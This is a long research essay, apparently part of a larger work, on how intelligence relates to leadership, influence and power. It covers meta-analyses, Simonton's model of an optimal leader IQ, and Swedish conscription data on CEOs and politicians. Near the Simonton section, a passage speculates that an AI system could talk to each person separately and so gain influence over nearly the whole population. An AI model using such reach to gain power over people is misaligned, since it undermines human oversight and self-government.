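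That figure rests on only 14 studies, however, and a later analysis did not reproduce it. *Trait and Behavioral Theories of Leadership* (DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues, 2011) found a correlation of just 0.04 between a leader's intelligence and the group's performance, based on only six samples and 291 people, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.16. The lack of a correction for range restriction lowers this estimate somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the difference. The paper also reported a correlation of 0.15 for leaders' effectiveness more generally, but it took that number from Judge's meta-analysis, so it is not independent confirmation. The effect of a leader's intelligence on what a group achieves could plausibly be anywhere from negligible to moderate.

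Nobody seems to have repeated the 2004 meta-analysis on a similar scale, perhaps partly because researchers' interests have shifted. *A Bibliometric Review of Research on Intelligence in Leadership Studies*, which covers work from 1991 to 2022, describes how emotional intelligence (roughly, skill at recognising and handling emotions) became the field's main focus.

### When a leader's intelligence helps

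An average correlation can hide situations in which intelligence matters a lot and others in which it doesn't matter at all. In 1987, Fred Fiedler, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and Joseph Garcia proposed cognitive resource theory to explain when a leader's intelligence matters. They reasoned that intelligent leaders make better plans and decisions, but a plan helps the group only if its members hear it and carry it out, so the leader has to be willing to tell people what to do. The leader also needs to be free to think. A leader worried about an angry boss may use their intelligence on the worry and fall back on habit, in which case experience is more useful.

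Judge and colleagues tested both parts of the theory. The correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.33 among leaders under little stress and −0.04 among those under high stress. It was 0.27 among directive leaders and −0.09 among the rest.

These results fit the theory well, but few studies had measured stress or directiveness, so the figures are less certain than the overall average. The studies also did not assign leaders to stressful conditions, so stress may not have caused the differences. A leader whose team is failing will feel stressed because of it, and stressed leaders may do different kinds of work from the others. Clever leaders who say little may also be harder to understand or less interested in leading, and might do no better if someone made them give orders.

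If Fiedler was right, a member's intelligence has little effect on the group unless they share their ideas. The theory also implies that a calm leader of ordinary ability may do as well as a brilliant one under severe pressure. Neither point means that high intelligence is itself a disadvantage, though some psychologists think it can become one when leaders are far more intelligent than their followers.

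### Intelligence compared with personality

Some personality traits predict leadership better than intelligence does. A 2002 meta-analysis that Judge also worked on pooled 222 correlations from 73 samples between leadership and the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Its figures are not corrected for range restriction, so the comparable figure for intelligence is 0.21, not 0.27.

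| Trait | Correlation with leadership |
|---|---|
| Extraversion (being outgoing and assertive) | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness (being dependable and organised) | 0.28 |
| Openness to experience (being curious and imaginative) | 0.24 |
| Intelligence | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness (being kind and cooperative) | 0.08 |
| Neuroticism (being anxious and easily upset) | −0.24 |

The differences near the top are modest, and a different choice of studies might change the order, but intelligence does not stand out among the traits associated with leadership. The other traits also have little to do with intelligence. In the data that DeRue and colleagues assembled, intelligence correlated 0.02 with extraversion and −0.04 with conscientiousness. The most intelligent person in a group is therefore about as likely as the others to be outgoing or reliable, and someone else will often have the best mix of qualities.

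DeRue's team also calculated how much each trait contributes when all the traits and gender are considered together. The traits explained 22% of the variance in leaders' overall effectiveness. Extraversion accounted for about 35% of that explained variance, conscientiousness for about 27%, and intelligence for only about 8%. For group performance, conscientiousness accounted for more than 60% of the explained variance and intelligence for less than 2%, though this result is less reliable because it draws on the six small samples.

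Extraversion helped leaders' reputations much more than it helped their groups. It correlated 0.31 with leaders' overall effectiveness, but not at all with how well their groups performed. The second figure comes from only 135 people, so a moderate benefit could have been missed. *Narcissism and Leadership*, a meta-analysis, provides better evidence that groups reward the wrong qualities. It reports that narcissists (people with an inflated view of themselves) are more likely to become leaders, apparently because they tend to be extraverted, but are no more effective than other leaders.

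### The people who talk most

Outgoing people talk more, and that alone may help make them leaders. Psychologists call this the babble hypothesis. Its strong form holds that only the quantity of a person's speech matters, not its quality.

*Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020) examined the idea with 256 students in 33 groups of four to ten. Each group played a computer simulation in which it either commanded military units or ran a business. The students had 10 minutes to plan and 60 minutes to play, and the researchers picked one member of each group at random to operate the controls. After each phase, everyone named one to five people who had emerged as leaders.

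Students who spoke for longer received more votes, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence, personality, gender, knowledge of the game and who had the controls. Men also received about one extra vote on average "just for being a man", according to Neil MacLaren, the lead researcher, quoted in *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders* (Dolan, 2021).

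Intelligence could still matter despite this result. If clever people talk more because they have more to contribute, and win votes by talking, then intelligence is a cause of their success. An analysis that compares only people who spoke for the same length of time would not show this effect. Michael Johnson, a management researcher at Louisiana State University, told LSU's *Research@Ourso* (2025) that speaking time is associated with intelligence but may be a better sign of other qualities, such as dominance.

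Johnson and his colleagues ran a newer study with 198 students in 38 teams. The teams met on Zoom and tried to climb a simulated Mount Everest. Each member had information that no one else had, such as a weather forecast or a report on a climber's health, so everyone had a reason to speak. The researchers assigned the roles at random and timed each person's speech from the recordings. Students who talked more were again more likely to emerge as leaders, and their teammates had a fairly good idea of who had talked most, according to Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues, in *Signaling with babble?*

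Unlike MacLaren's team, Loignon and colleagues found that gender made little difference once they accounted for speaking time. Women may still be at a disadvantage if they speak less. In one of the five studies in *Who Gets the Floor?*, women spoke less than men, which helped to explain why fewer of them became leaders.

Neither MacLaren nor Loignon controlled how long each person talked, so part of the link between talking and leadership may exist because people who already feel in charge talk more. Older experiments did try to change how much people talked. In 1965, Alex Bavelas and colleagues used private signal lights to encourage a quiet member of a discussion group to speak and to discourage the others. The quiet member spoke more, and the group then ranked him higher as a leader. In 1975, Richard Sorrentino and Robert Boutillier placed an actor in groups and varied both how much he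 said and how good it was. The amount he said affected whether the others saw him as a leader more than the quality did, though better contributions made him seem more competent.

These experiments also show that a group's leader may not lead it well. MacLaren told Dolan, citing research by Anita Woolley, that groups tend to perform worse when a few people do most of the talking. If an intelligent member is content to listen, the group may end up with a worse plan as well as a less intelligent leader.

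Most of these groups were students who worked together for about an hour without a boss. MacLaren said that the few studies of groups with known formal ranks have produced less consistent results, and that nobody yet knows why. In an army or a company, someone higher up has usually chosen the leader before the meeting begins, and a talkative subordinate has to persuade that leader.

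## Can a leader be too intelligent for the group?

Someone may be so much more intelligent than a group that its members won't follow them. Leta Hollingworth, an American psychologist who studied gifted children in the first half of the twentieth century, thought that children of average ability were usually led by a child with an IQ between 115 and 130, and rarely by one with a much higher score. In 1985 Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, proposed a mathematical theory of why this might happen. If he is right, intelligence increases influence only up to a point, and someone far more intelligent than the rest of the group has almost none.

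### Simonton's four models

Simonton developed the theory through four models, each adding an assumption to the one before. He used an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 16.

The superiority model assumes that people follow whoever is best at solving problems, so a person's influence depends on how many others they outscore. Someone with an IQ of 100 outscores 50% of people, someone with 116 outscores 84%, and someone with 132 outscores 98%. More intelligence never reduces influence in this model, but the gains shrink: going from 100 to 116 adds 34 percentage points, and the next 16 IQ points add only 14. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a summary of his publications, Simonton writes that further intelligence makes a negligible difference in this model beyond an IQ of about 120.

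In the comprehension model, followers also have to understand the leader. A very intelligent leader may propose solutions that are hard to grasp, describe them in complicated language, and seem too cerebral to be one of the group (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017, *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*). Simonton assumed that people can follow someone up to about one SD, or 16 points, above them. On that assumption, the best score for a leader is 108, because the 38% of people who score between 92 and 108 can then follow the leader, and no other 16-point range contains as many people.

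If a leader has an IQ of 108, 31% of people are more intelligent and can find flaws in the leader's plan. The criticism model accounts for these rivals, which raises the best IQ for a leader to 119.

The stratification model allows for groups with different average IQs, such as a youth gang and a national parliament. If a group's average is 110, the best score for its leader rises to 129. Simonton expected the ideal gap between leader and followers to be between 8 and 20 points, small in groups that mainly want support and harmony and larger in groups with a difficult task. Antonakis and his co-authors point out that even Sheldon Cooper, the socially inept physicist in the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, could lead a group if its members were clever enough.

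### Where the figure of 119 comes from

Let z be the leader's distance above the group average in SDs, and let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The share of people within one SD below the leader is Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1), and the share above the leader is 1 − Φ(z). In the criticism model, influence is the first share minus the second:

influence = 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1

Suppose a leader becomes slightly more intelligent. The people just overtaken count twice, because the leader loses them as critics and gains them as potential followers. But the least intelligent followers, who could only just understand the leader before, no longer can. If z is the leader's intelligence in standard deviations above the mean, influence peaks where the gain equals the loss, which happens when the bell curve is twice as high at z − 1 as at z. The ratio of the heights is e^(z − 1/2). Setting it equal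 to 2 gives z = 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.19, which is an IQ of 119 on a scale with a standard deviation of 16.

| Leader's IQ | z | Within reach | More intelligent | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
| 108 | 0.5 | 38.3% | 30.9% | 7.4 |
| 119 | 1.19 | 30.7% | 11.6% | 19.1 |
| 132 | 2 | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3 |
| 148 | 3 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 180 | 5 | 0.003% | 0.00003% | 0.003 |

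In a city of a million people, only about 31 could understand a leader whose intelligence was five standard deviations above the average. The leader would have no critics either, since on average fewer than one person in the city would be more intelligent.

The one-SD limit looks arbitrary, but the peak hardly depends on it. If people can follow a leader up to w SDs above them, the peak is w/2 + (ln 2)/w SDs above the mean. For any limit between 0.75 and 2 SDs, the best IQ stays between 119 and 122. But the influence of someone with an IQ of 180 depends almost entirely on the limit.

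The formula is also rather crude. It counts everyone more intelligent than the leader as an opponent and assumes that comprehension ends abruptly at a particular score. Taken literally, it even gives the isolated genius more influence than a person of average intelligence, whose influence score is negative. It is better for locating the peak than for comparing people far from it.

### The test on managers

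John Antonakis, a psychologist at the University of Lausanne, and Robert House had already collected the data when they turned to Simonton's 1985 theory. In EHS Today's *Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2017), Antonakis recalls being astonished at how closely the pattern matched the theory. He then invited Simonton to be a co-author.

The study covered 379 mid-level managers in 30 countries, more than a third of them in Switzerland. Most worked for seven multinational companies in fields such as insurance, food and banking. About eight colleagues, mostly subordinates but also some peers and the manager's boss, rated each manager anonymously. The researchers asked the companies to choose the raters so that managers could not pick their friends. The questionnaire covered ten styles of behaviour that people associate with good leaders, such as inspiring others, forming a strategy and removing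 obstacles, and three that they associate with bad ones, such as avoiding decisions.

Only 171 of the 379 managers have intelligence scores, because the researchers did not always have time to give the test. Those managers took the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test that companies often use in hiring, and their average IQ was about 111. The researchers then modeled how ratings varied with intelligence, allowing for a curved relationship and controlling for personality, age, gender, country, company and year.

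The curve bent downwards for eight of the ten good styles, though the evidence for one of them was weak. On average, it peaked at an IQ of about 120. At an IQ of 106, each additional SD of intelligence among the managers went with ratings 0.55 SDs higher. At 128, it went with ratings 0.61 SDs lower, a statistically significant decline. Colleagues' ratings of how effective and satisfying the managers were as leaders followed the same pattern.

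Fitting a curve for intelligence instead of a straight line explained about 3% more of the variance in ratings, a small gain but larger than the 0.5% or so that the straight line had added. If the curve is real, the weak average correlation between intelligence and leadership partly obscures a stronger positive correlation at lower scores.

Even then, the penalty for being very bright is mild. This kind of curve is symmetrical, so a manager with an IQ of 128 would get about the same ratings as the average manager in the study. Managers who are "too intelligent" in this sense lose an advantage, but most would still look competent to their colleagues.

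### How far to trust the downturn

Judging by the average and spread of the scores, about 40 of the 171 managers scored above the peak, and only about ten had an IQ of 128 or more. The researchers checked that no single unusual manager had produced the result, but a group of about ten is still weak evidence of a decline.

The method makes this worse, because Antonakis and his co-authors, writing in 2017, relied on a parabola, which has to fall after its peak. If the benefits of intelligence merely level off, a parabola can show a decline that isn't there. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, demonstrated this problem in 2018 and recommended fitting two straight lines instead, to see whether the second slopes downwards.

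The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. A parabola's slope changes at a constant rate, so the reported slopes imply a peak at an IQ of about 117, not 120. If the peak really is at 120, the decline at 128 is probably gentler than −0.61.

The match with Simonton's theory is also looser than it first appears. Simonton had predicted the shape of the curve three decades earlier, so it wasn't devised to fit these managers. But the exact prediction, a peak at 124, depended on the average IQ of the managers' subordinates, which nobody had measured. The researchers estimated it at 106 from typical scores for office workers. When the peak came out at 120, they suggested that they might have overestimated the subordinates' average by four points, or that the managers' work was more about people than about tasks, which would lower the ideal score towards 115. The difference was within the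 margin of error, but the theory is hard to refute if its prediction can be adjusted this much after the result is known.

The study also could not test whether the ideal score rises with the group's average, because nobody gave the teams an intelligence test. A University of Lausanne news item states that the best IQ for a leader "depended directly on the average intelligence of their team", but that is a prediction of the theory rather than a result of the study.

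The researchers predicted that very intelligent managers would score lower on good leadership styles and higher on bad ones, but the prediction about bad styles failed. Fradera (2017), in *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, concludes that these managers weren't falling into bad habits but "struggling to use the good ones". He adds that the findings cannot explain why. The researchers did not record how the managers spoke or whether anyone misunderstood them.

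Promotion could produce the same pattern without any failure of communication. Companies may quickly promote people who are both brilliant and good with others. Brilliant people who are still middle managers in their late thirties would then tend to have weaker social skills, and their colleagues would rate them lower for it.

Other research makes it unlikely that very high intelligence is a general disadvantage. In 2021 Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life, using four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. They found no point at which higher scores became harmful. However, they did not ask colleagues to rate managers, so a very intelligent manager could still do well in life but be somewhat less popular at work.

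A leader whom colleagues rate poorly may still get good results, as Antonakis and his co-authors acknowledge. They expect intelligence to matter more for objective performance and in senior posts. Paul Sackett, the psychologist who questioned the usual corrections for range restriction, said in the Scientific American article *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* that the study shows a need to find out what very intelligent leaders do that puts followers off. He said it would be wrong to conclude that companies shouldn't hire them.

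### Brilliant presidents

Researchers can compare popularity with performance among American presidents, though none of the evidence comes from intelligence tests. Simonton (2018), in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, describes how researchers took descriptions of 39 presidents from biographical works and removed all identifying details. Other people then marked which adjectives applied to each man. One group of adjectives, including "curious", "inventive" and "intelligent", formed a trait that Simonton calls Intellectual Brilliance.

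Presidents' scores for brilliance correlated at 0.56 with experts' ratings of their performance. Estimates of their IQs, which draw on how early they developed as children, correlated at only 0.31 to 0.34. John Quincy Adams had the highest estimated IQ, between 165 and 175, but experts consider him only slightly better than average. Thomas Jefferson's estimated IQ was lower, between 145 and 160, but he scored highest for brilliance, and experts usually rank him among the top four presidents.

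Some of the 0.56 may come from how people judge greatness. In an experiment Simonton published in 1986, students judged anonymous leaders from six facts, including years in office, intelligence, and whether the leader was assassinated. Their judgements closely matched the historians' ratings. Assassination raises a president's standing even though it isn't an achievement, so historians may also give presidents credit simply for being intelligent.

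Voters seem less impressed by intelligence. According to Antonakis and colleagues, the brightest presidents entered office with the narrowest margins of victory. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb, who wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". Warren Harding fits this remark. He had the lowest score for brilliance and experts often call him the worst president, yet he won the 1920 election by about 26 percentage points.

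But Harding's party would probably have won that year with almost anyone, and margins of victory have many other causes. Jefferson needed the House of Representatives to make him president in 1801 because the rules of the time let his running mate tie with him. Four years later he won 162 of 176 electoral votes. In *America's Smartest (and 'Dumbest') Presidents*, Simonton told VOA that the country could have such bright presidents early on partly because they did not have to win a popular vote. A proper test would also need to include the candidates who lost, because if voters mind brilliance, the losers should on average have been more brilliant than the winners.

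### Can a clever leader speak simply?

Simonton's theory assumes that very intelligent leaders do not simplify what they say. Antonakis and his co-authors defend this assumption by arguing that a simplified message may seem condescending to less intelligent listeners and unsophisticated to the rest. They accept that if leaders did simplify and everyone approved, comprehension would no longer matter and the superiority model would apply, in which more intelligence never reduces a leader's influence.

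People can adapt their speech. In 1973 Marilyn Shatz and Rochel Gelman found that even four-year-olds use shorter and simpler sentences with two-year-olds than with adults. Plain language also doesn't necessarily make a speaker seem less intelligent. In 2006 Daniel Oppenheimer gave students different versions of the same texts, and they thought the writer was more intelligent when the text was simpler.

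It is hard to know what other people will understand. In a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, people tapped out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and expected listeners to recognise about half of them. The listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads and did not realise how little the tapping conveyed. An intelligent leader may make the same mistake, but one who is good at understanding other people's minds should make it less often.

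Antonakis recommends that very intelligent leaders use metaphors and speak charismatically, which suggests that the problem has a solution. He gives Barack Obama as an example. Scientific American's *How Smart Should the President Be?* mentions a commentator who thought Obama was too intelligent for Republicans to understand. Obama still won two presidential elections, so a leader who fails to reach one audience can evidently win over another.

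A human leader often has to address everyone at once, so an explanation that suits one listener may bore or offend the next. An AI system can avoid this problem by talking to each person separately, because many copies of it can hold different conversations at the same time. If it also judged each listener well, the limit in Simonton's formula would no longer be one SD. A speaker five SDs above the average could reach half the population if the limit were five SDs, and 98% if it were seven. Almost nobody would be intelligent enough to act as a critic, so hardly anything in the formula would still limit the speaker.

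Even a speaker who couldn't adapt might be understood through intermediaries. Very few people can follow a paper on quantum physics, but some of them write textbooks, and teachers who understand the textbooks explain the ideas to teenagers. Each person in the chain only has to understand someone slightly ahead of them. But anyone in the chain can change a would-be leader's message or refuse to pass it on.

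People may also understand a leader without following them. A leader who explains things simply can still be an outsider to the group. Some plans are too complicated for followers to check even when they grasp the general idea, so they have to take the rest on trust. Followers may also understand a plan perfectly and reject it because they would lose their jobs.

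## How intelligent are the people at the top of firms and governments?

Most of the leaders in these studies were students in discussion groups or middle managers, who had little power. Better evidence on people near the top comes from Sweden, where the armed forces used to test almost every man at 18. The men who later ran large companies had a mean IQ of about 116, clearly above average, but future doctors had scored slightly higher.

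*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked the test results of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to records of who ran Swedish companies from 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men were chief executive officers (CEOs) at some point in those years.

The men took four tests, covering reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist then interviewed each man and rated what economists call non-cognitive ability, which here includes initiative, persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The armed forces also measured the men's height. The table gives each group's average in standard deviations above the mean for all men. Small firms have assets of less than 100 million kronor (about $13 million), and large firms have more than 10 billion ($1.3 billion).

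| Group | Men | Cognitive ability | Non-cognitive ability | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs of small firms | 21,937 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| CEOs of large firms | 148 | 1.04 | 1.30 | 0.67 |
| Doctors | 9,384 | 1.21 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Lawyers | 6,192 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Engineers | 39,567 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

CEOs of large firms stood out most for their non-cognitive ability. Their cognitive ability was about the same as that of engineers overall, and slightly below that of the doctors, lawyers and engineers who earned as much as they did. The two measures are not entirely separate, because the psychologists who rated non-cognitive ability took the cognitive test results into account.

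Intelligence also varied with how a man came to run his company. CEOs of non-family firms averaged about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, while founders and heirs who ran family firms averaged about 0.3. Differences in firm size and industry account for roughly half of that gap. Heirs may not have had to compete with anyone outside the family, and founders did not need a board to choose them.

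### Necessary but not sufficient

Adams and colleagues conclude that the three traits "appear necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. The armed forces sorted the cognitive scores into nine bands, with 9 as the highest.

| Band | Share of all men | Share of large-firm CEOs | Second share divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 20.2% | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 15.0% | 0.7% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 22.3% | 7.4% | 0.3 |
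| 6 | 17.3% | 23.0% | 1.3 |
| 7 | 13.0% | 30.4% | 2.3 |
| 8 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 2.7 |
| 9 | 4.2% | 16.9% | 4.0 |

Only one of the 148 large-firm CEOs came from the bottom four bands, which contain more than a third of all men. A reasonably good score was therefore close to necessary, though perhaps only indirectly, because 86% of these CEOs had a degree and a low score makes it harder to get one. In small firms, by contrast, about one CEO in six came from the bottom four bands.

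A high score was far from enough to make a man head of a large firm. Of the roughly 53,000 men in the top band, 25 ran one, or about 1 in 2,100. The rate in the middle band was about 1 in 26,000, so men in the top band were about twelve times as likely to get such a post.

The three traits together predict who becomes a CEO better than intelligence alone does. Adams and colleagues weighted each trait by how well it predicted becoming a CEO, which gave non-cognitive ability 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12% (rounded). The median large-firm CEO outscored 83% of men in cognitive ability and 95% on the combined measure. More than 60,000 men still scored higher than he did on the combined measure, and only 74 of them were among the 148 large-firm CEOs.

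The same median CEO earned more than 99.9% of men. (A 2014 working paper by Adams and colleagues put large-firm CEOs in the top 0.2% for pay.) Large-firm CEOs earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after accounting for the three traits. Accounting for ability also barely weakened the link between a firm's size and its CEO's pay. This counts against one possible explanation, that huge companies pay a lot for small differences in ability because a slightly better decision is worth far more to them. Companies may be paying for something that the armed forces did not measure, or the pay may have little to do with ability.

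### Is height a better predictor?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests in an essay that extreme power might correlate even less with skill at abstract reasoning than with height. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes. He is arguing against the idea that AI systems will become powerful simply by getting better at tasks such as coding.

Among Swedish men, cognitive ability predicted becoming a CEO better than height did. The heads of large firms were 4.4 centimetres taller than the average man, but their lead in cognitive ability was larger when both were measured in standard deviations (SDs). With all three traits taken into account, an extra SD of cognitive ability raised a man's chance of being a CEO two and a half times as much as an extra SD of height. This means that an extra centimetre of height raised his chance about as much as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

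Small-firm CEOs' lead in cognitive ability was 2.5 times their lead in height, but for large-firm CEOs the ratio was only about 1.5. If this ratio kept falling, Patel could still be right about presidents and dictators. But the drop depends on just 148 men, and the two size classes in between show no steady trend.

One reader of the essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader argued that intelligence can be important for gaining power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. The Swedish figures support this argument, since nobody in the bottom fifth ran a large firm.

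### The arithmetic of extreme power

A modest correlation is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that intelligence and power are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and a straight line describes the average relationship between them. If their correlation is r, people who are z SDs above average in power will be r × z SDs above average in intelligence, on average. The higher estimate of r from the research on leadership ratings is 0.27. People at the one-in-a-million level of power are 4.75 SDs above average in power, so they would average about 0.27 × 4.75 = 1.28 SDs above the mean in intelligence, or an IQ of about 119.

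The most powerful people would still differ widely in intelligence. The standard deviation of their IQs would be 15 × √(1 − 0.27²), or about 14.4 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. About 23% of them would have an IQ above 130, ten times the usual share, and about 9% would be below 100. Only about one in 6,000 of them would also be one in a million in intelligence.

The next table shows the average IQ of people at three levels of power for different correlations.

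| Correlation | One in 100 | One in 10,000 | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 107 | 112 | 115 |
| 0.27 | 109 | 115 | 119 |
| 0.50 | 117 | 128 | 136 |
| 0.80 | 128 | 145 | 157 |

Very intelligent people are rare among the powerful mainly because they are rare everywhere. Someone with an IQ of 115 has a smaller chance of reaching the top than someone with an IQ of 160, but there are thousands of times as many people with an IQ of 115. On average, people who are one in a million in intelligence would have more power than about 90% of the population, but very few of them would be at the top.

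The Swedish results allow a rough check. The 148 large-firm CEOs were about 1 in 8,600 of the men in the sample. If they had been the 148 most powerful men, they would have averaged about 3.9 SDs above the mean in power, and a correlation of 0.27 between power and intelligence would put them 1.06 SDs above the mean in intelligence. Their actual average was 1.04. The agreement must be partly luck, because the list of CEOs leaves out bankers and politicians, many of whom have more power than the head of a manufacturer.

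American evidence suggests a stronger link. In 2013 the psychologist Jonathan Wai estimated that 38.6% of Fortune 500 CEOs had attended a university so selective that its students were probably in the top 1% for ability. Taken at face value, that figure would imply a correlation of more than 0.4. But selective universities also admit people for their money and connections, and future CEOs are especially likely to have both.

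In the calculation above, every extra IQ point improves a person's prospects, and the powerful still average 119. An average near 120 is therefore no evidence that higher scores do any harm, even though 119 happens to match Simonton's best IQ for a leader. Warne (2026), in *What IQ Do Most CEOs Have?*, considers the Swedish results consistent with an ideal of around 120.

### Does the link disappear among top earners?

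The arithmetic works only if the correlation holds all the way up, and Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) argue in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* that it does not. Among 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the conscription test, average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it levelled off at about one SD above the mean, according to the abstract, as reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges, members of parliament and similar groups were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

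The researchers believe that luck and family background probably play a major role at the top, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023). Early luck can bring better contacts and offers, so two equally able people can end up with very different incomes. Fortune (2023) quotes their conclusion that people with extraordinary wages are no "more deserving" than those who earn half as much.

The test's low ceiling probably explains little of the plateau. Everyone with an IQ above about 126 falls into the top band, so the test cannot measure differences among them. But the plateau lies at around one SD above the mean, well below the ceiling, so most of the top earners were not in the top band. Suppose that a fifth of the men in one wage group are in that band, and that they are 0.3 SDs brighter than the top-band men in the group below. The ceiling would then hide only 0.06 SDs of the difference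 between the two groups' averages.

A more serious problem is that the plateau did not appear in Finland. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), the economist Marko Terviö repeated the analysis with more than 300,000 Finnish men who had also taken tests as conscripts. He found that ability rose more steeply near the top of the earnings distribution. The top 1% of earners were on average at the 80th percentile of the test, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings. The shape of the curve hardly changed when he used much finer scores instead of the nine bands, which further weakens the objection about the ceiling.

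Terviö's paper is a preliminary draft, and his data list the highest wages as a single figure, which should have made the curve flatter, if anything. He could not explain why the two countries differ. He suggests that they may divide income between wages and capital differently, or that some future high earners in Sweden did not try hard on the test.

The mix of occupations may also contribute to the Swedish plateau. In the data of Adams and colleagues, finance professionals earned more than doctors on average (1.07 million kronor against 834,000) but had scored only 0.6 SDs above the mean, half as far above it as doctors. If the share of finance professionals grows and the share of doctors shrinks at higher wages, average ability can level off even though abler people earn more within each profession. Among CEOs, earnings rose almost in a straight line with cognitive ability, and the rise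 continued even when the researchers split the top band into four groups of about 1% of men each. But Finland has doctors and finance professionals too, so the mix of occupations cannot be the whole explanation.

Top earners are similarly intelligent in the two countries. The 80th percentile in Finland is also roughly one SD above the mean, so the typical member of the top 1% is not exceptionally intelligent in either country.

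### Politicians

Economists have a reason to think politics might attract less able people. A surgeon who enters politics gives up far more income than a badly paid clerk does, and able people can benefit from good government while leaving the work to others.

Sweden does not fit this prediction. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) examined all of the country's municipal politicians and members of parliament in *Who Becomes a Politician?* For men, they had conscripts' scores for intelligence and leadership potential. To include women, they also estimated ability from whether a person earned more than others with similar characteristics. Politicians were on average more intelligent and better suited to leadership than the people they represented. This held even in comparisons within the same family, so a privileged upbringing cannot explain the whole difference. Politicians came from rich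 and poor homes in fairly even proportions.

Most Swedish councillors keep their ordinary jobs, so an able person gives up less by serving than the theory assumes. Swedish parties also largely decide the order in which candidates win seats, so the result may reflect the parties' judgement more than the voters'. Finnish voters have more influence because they choose an individual candidate. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2025) used conscripts' tests to compare Finnish candidates, elected politicians and the general population. The Stockholm School of Economics describes the study as part of growing evidence that political systems can select competent leaders even where voters have a lot of influence. That evidence gives little support to the idea that voters avoid clever candidates, although competence here includes personality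 as well as intelligence.

Conscription tests may underestimate politicians' intelligence in a wider sense that includes charisma. The forum essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* argues that charisma is partly a mental skill, though not one that people usually have in mind when they call someone intelligent. Most of the politicians tested were local councillors, who have far less power than a prime minister, and nobody has comparable scores for dictators.

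### What higher scores still bring

There is good evidence that intelligence helps people gain power, even if the most powerful are rarely the most intelligent. In the Swedish data, a man's chance of running a large firm rose with every band of cognitive ability above the third. There was no sign of the decline that Antonakis and his co-authors found in colleagues' ratings of very intelligent middle managers. Non-cognitive ability better predicted who became a CEO, but cognitive ability was slightly more strongly associated with CEOs' pay.

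How much intelligence matters once someone is in charge is less clear. Adams and colleagues followed nearly 1,700 CEOs who had each run at least two firms, to see whether they kept the same management style when they changed firms. The three traits, including intelligence, explained almost none of the differences in style between CEOs. More intelligent CEOs had slightly lower operating returns, perhaps because struggling firms try harder to hire intelligent CEOs.

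Accounting research has found small benefits in firms with more intelligent CEOs. *CEO IQ and earnings quality in private firms* (2025) matched Finnish conscripts' scores with company accounts. According to Warne, chief scientist at a company that sells IQ tests, profits predicted future cash flows better in firms with more intelligent CEOs, especially firms with a higher credit risk. Kaiser (2026), in *CEO IQ and Accounting Conservatism in Private Firms*, found that Swedish firms with such CEOs were also more cautious, meaning that they recorded losses promptly and waited for firmer evidence before recording gains. He had considered that clever CEOs might instead be better at delaying bad news. Both findings are about bookkeeping and do not show that intelligence helps anyone become a CEO. The CEOs' intelligence may not even explain the better bookkeeping, since careful firms may prefer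 to hire clever people.

### Do the ablest people want to be in charge?

The cleverest people might be able to reach the top but prefer other work. In the Swedish sample, about 2,600 doctors and 25 heads of large firms were in the highest cognitive band. Most of those doctors had probably never tried to run a company. Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company* reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the smartest people may not consider the pay worth the pressure and uncertainty.

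The researchers, however, doubt that preferences explain much. About 18,000 men with a better combination of traits than the median large-firm CEO had chosen careers in corporate management, and 3,610 of them already ran smaller companies. It is hard to believe that nearly all of these men would have turned down a bigger job. Some might have, since running a family business in a small town involves much less public scrutiny than running a multinational, but the 3,610 had at least shown they were willing to be in charge.

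There were also only 148 large-firm CEO posts for 18,000 well-qualified managers, so more than 99% of these managers would have missed out even if boards had chosen nobody else. But scarcity cannot explain why half of the posts went to men with a weaker combination of traits. Adams and colleagues suggest that relevant experience, useful connections or a lucky internship may matter more once a candidate is good enough.

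If the ablest people don't want power, they might take it as soon as they changed their minds. If they want it and fail to get it, intelligence and motivation are not enough for the smarter party to rule, because someone else controls the appointment. The second explanation looks more likely for corporate managers. Nobody can tell which explanation fits the doctors, because so few of them have sought power.

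## Why do people obey someone who is not the smartest?

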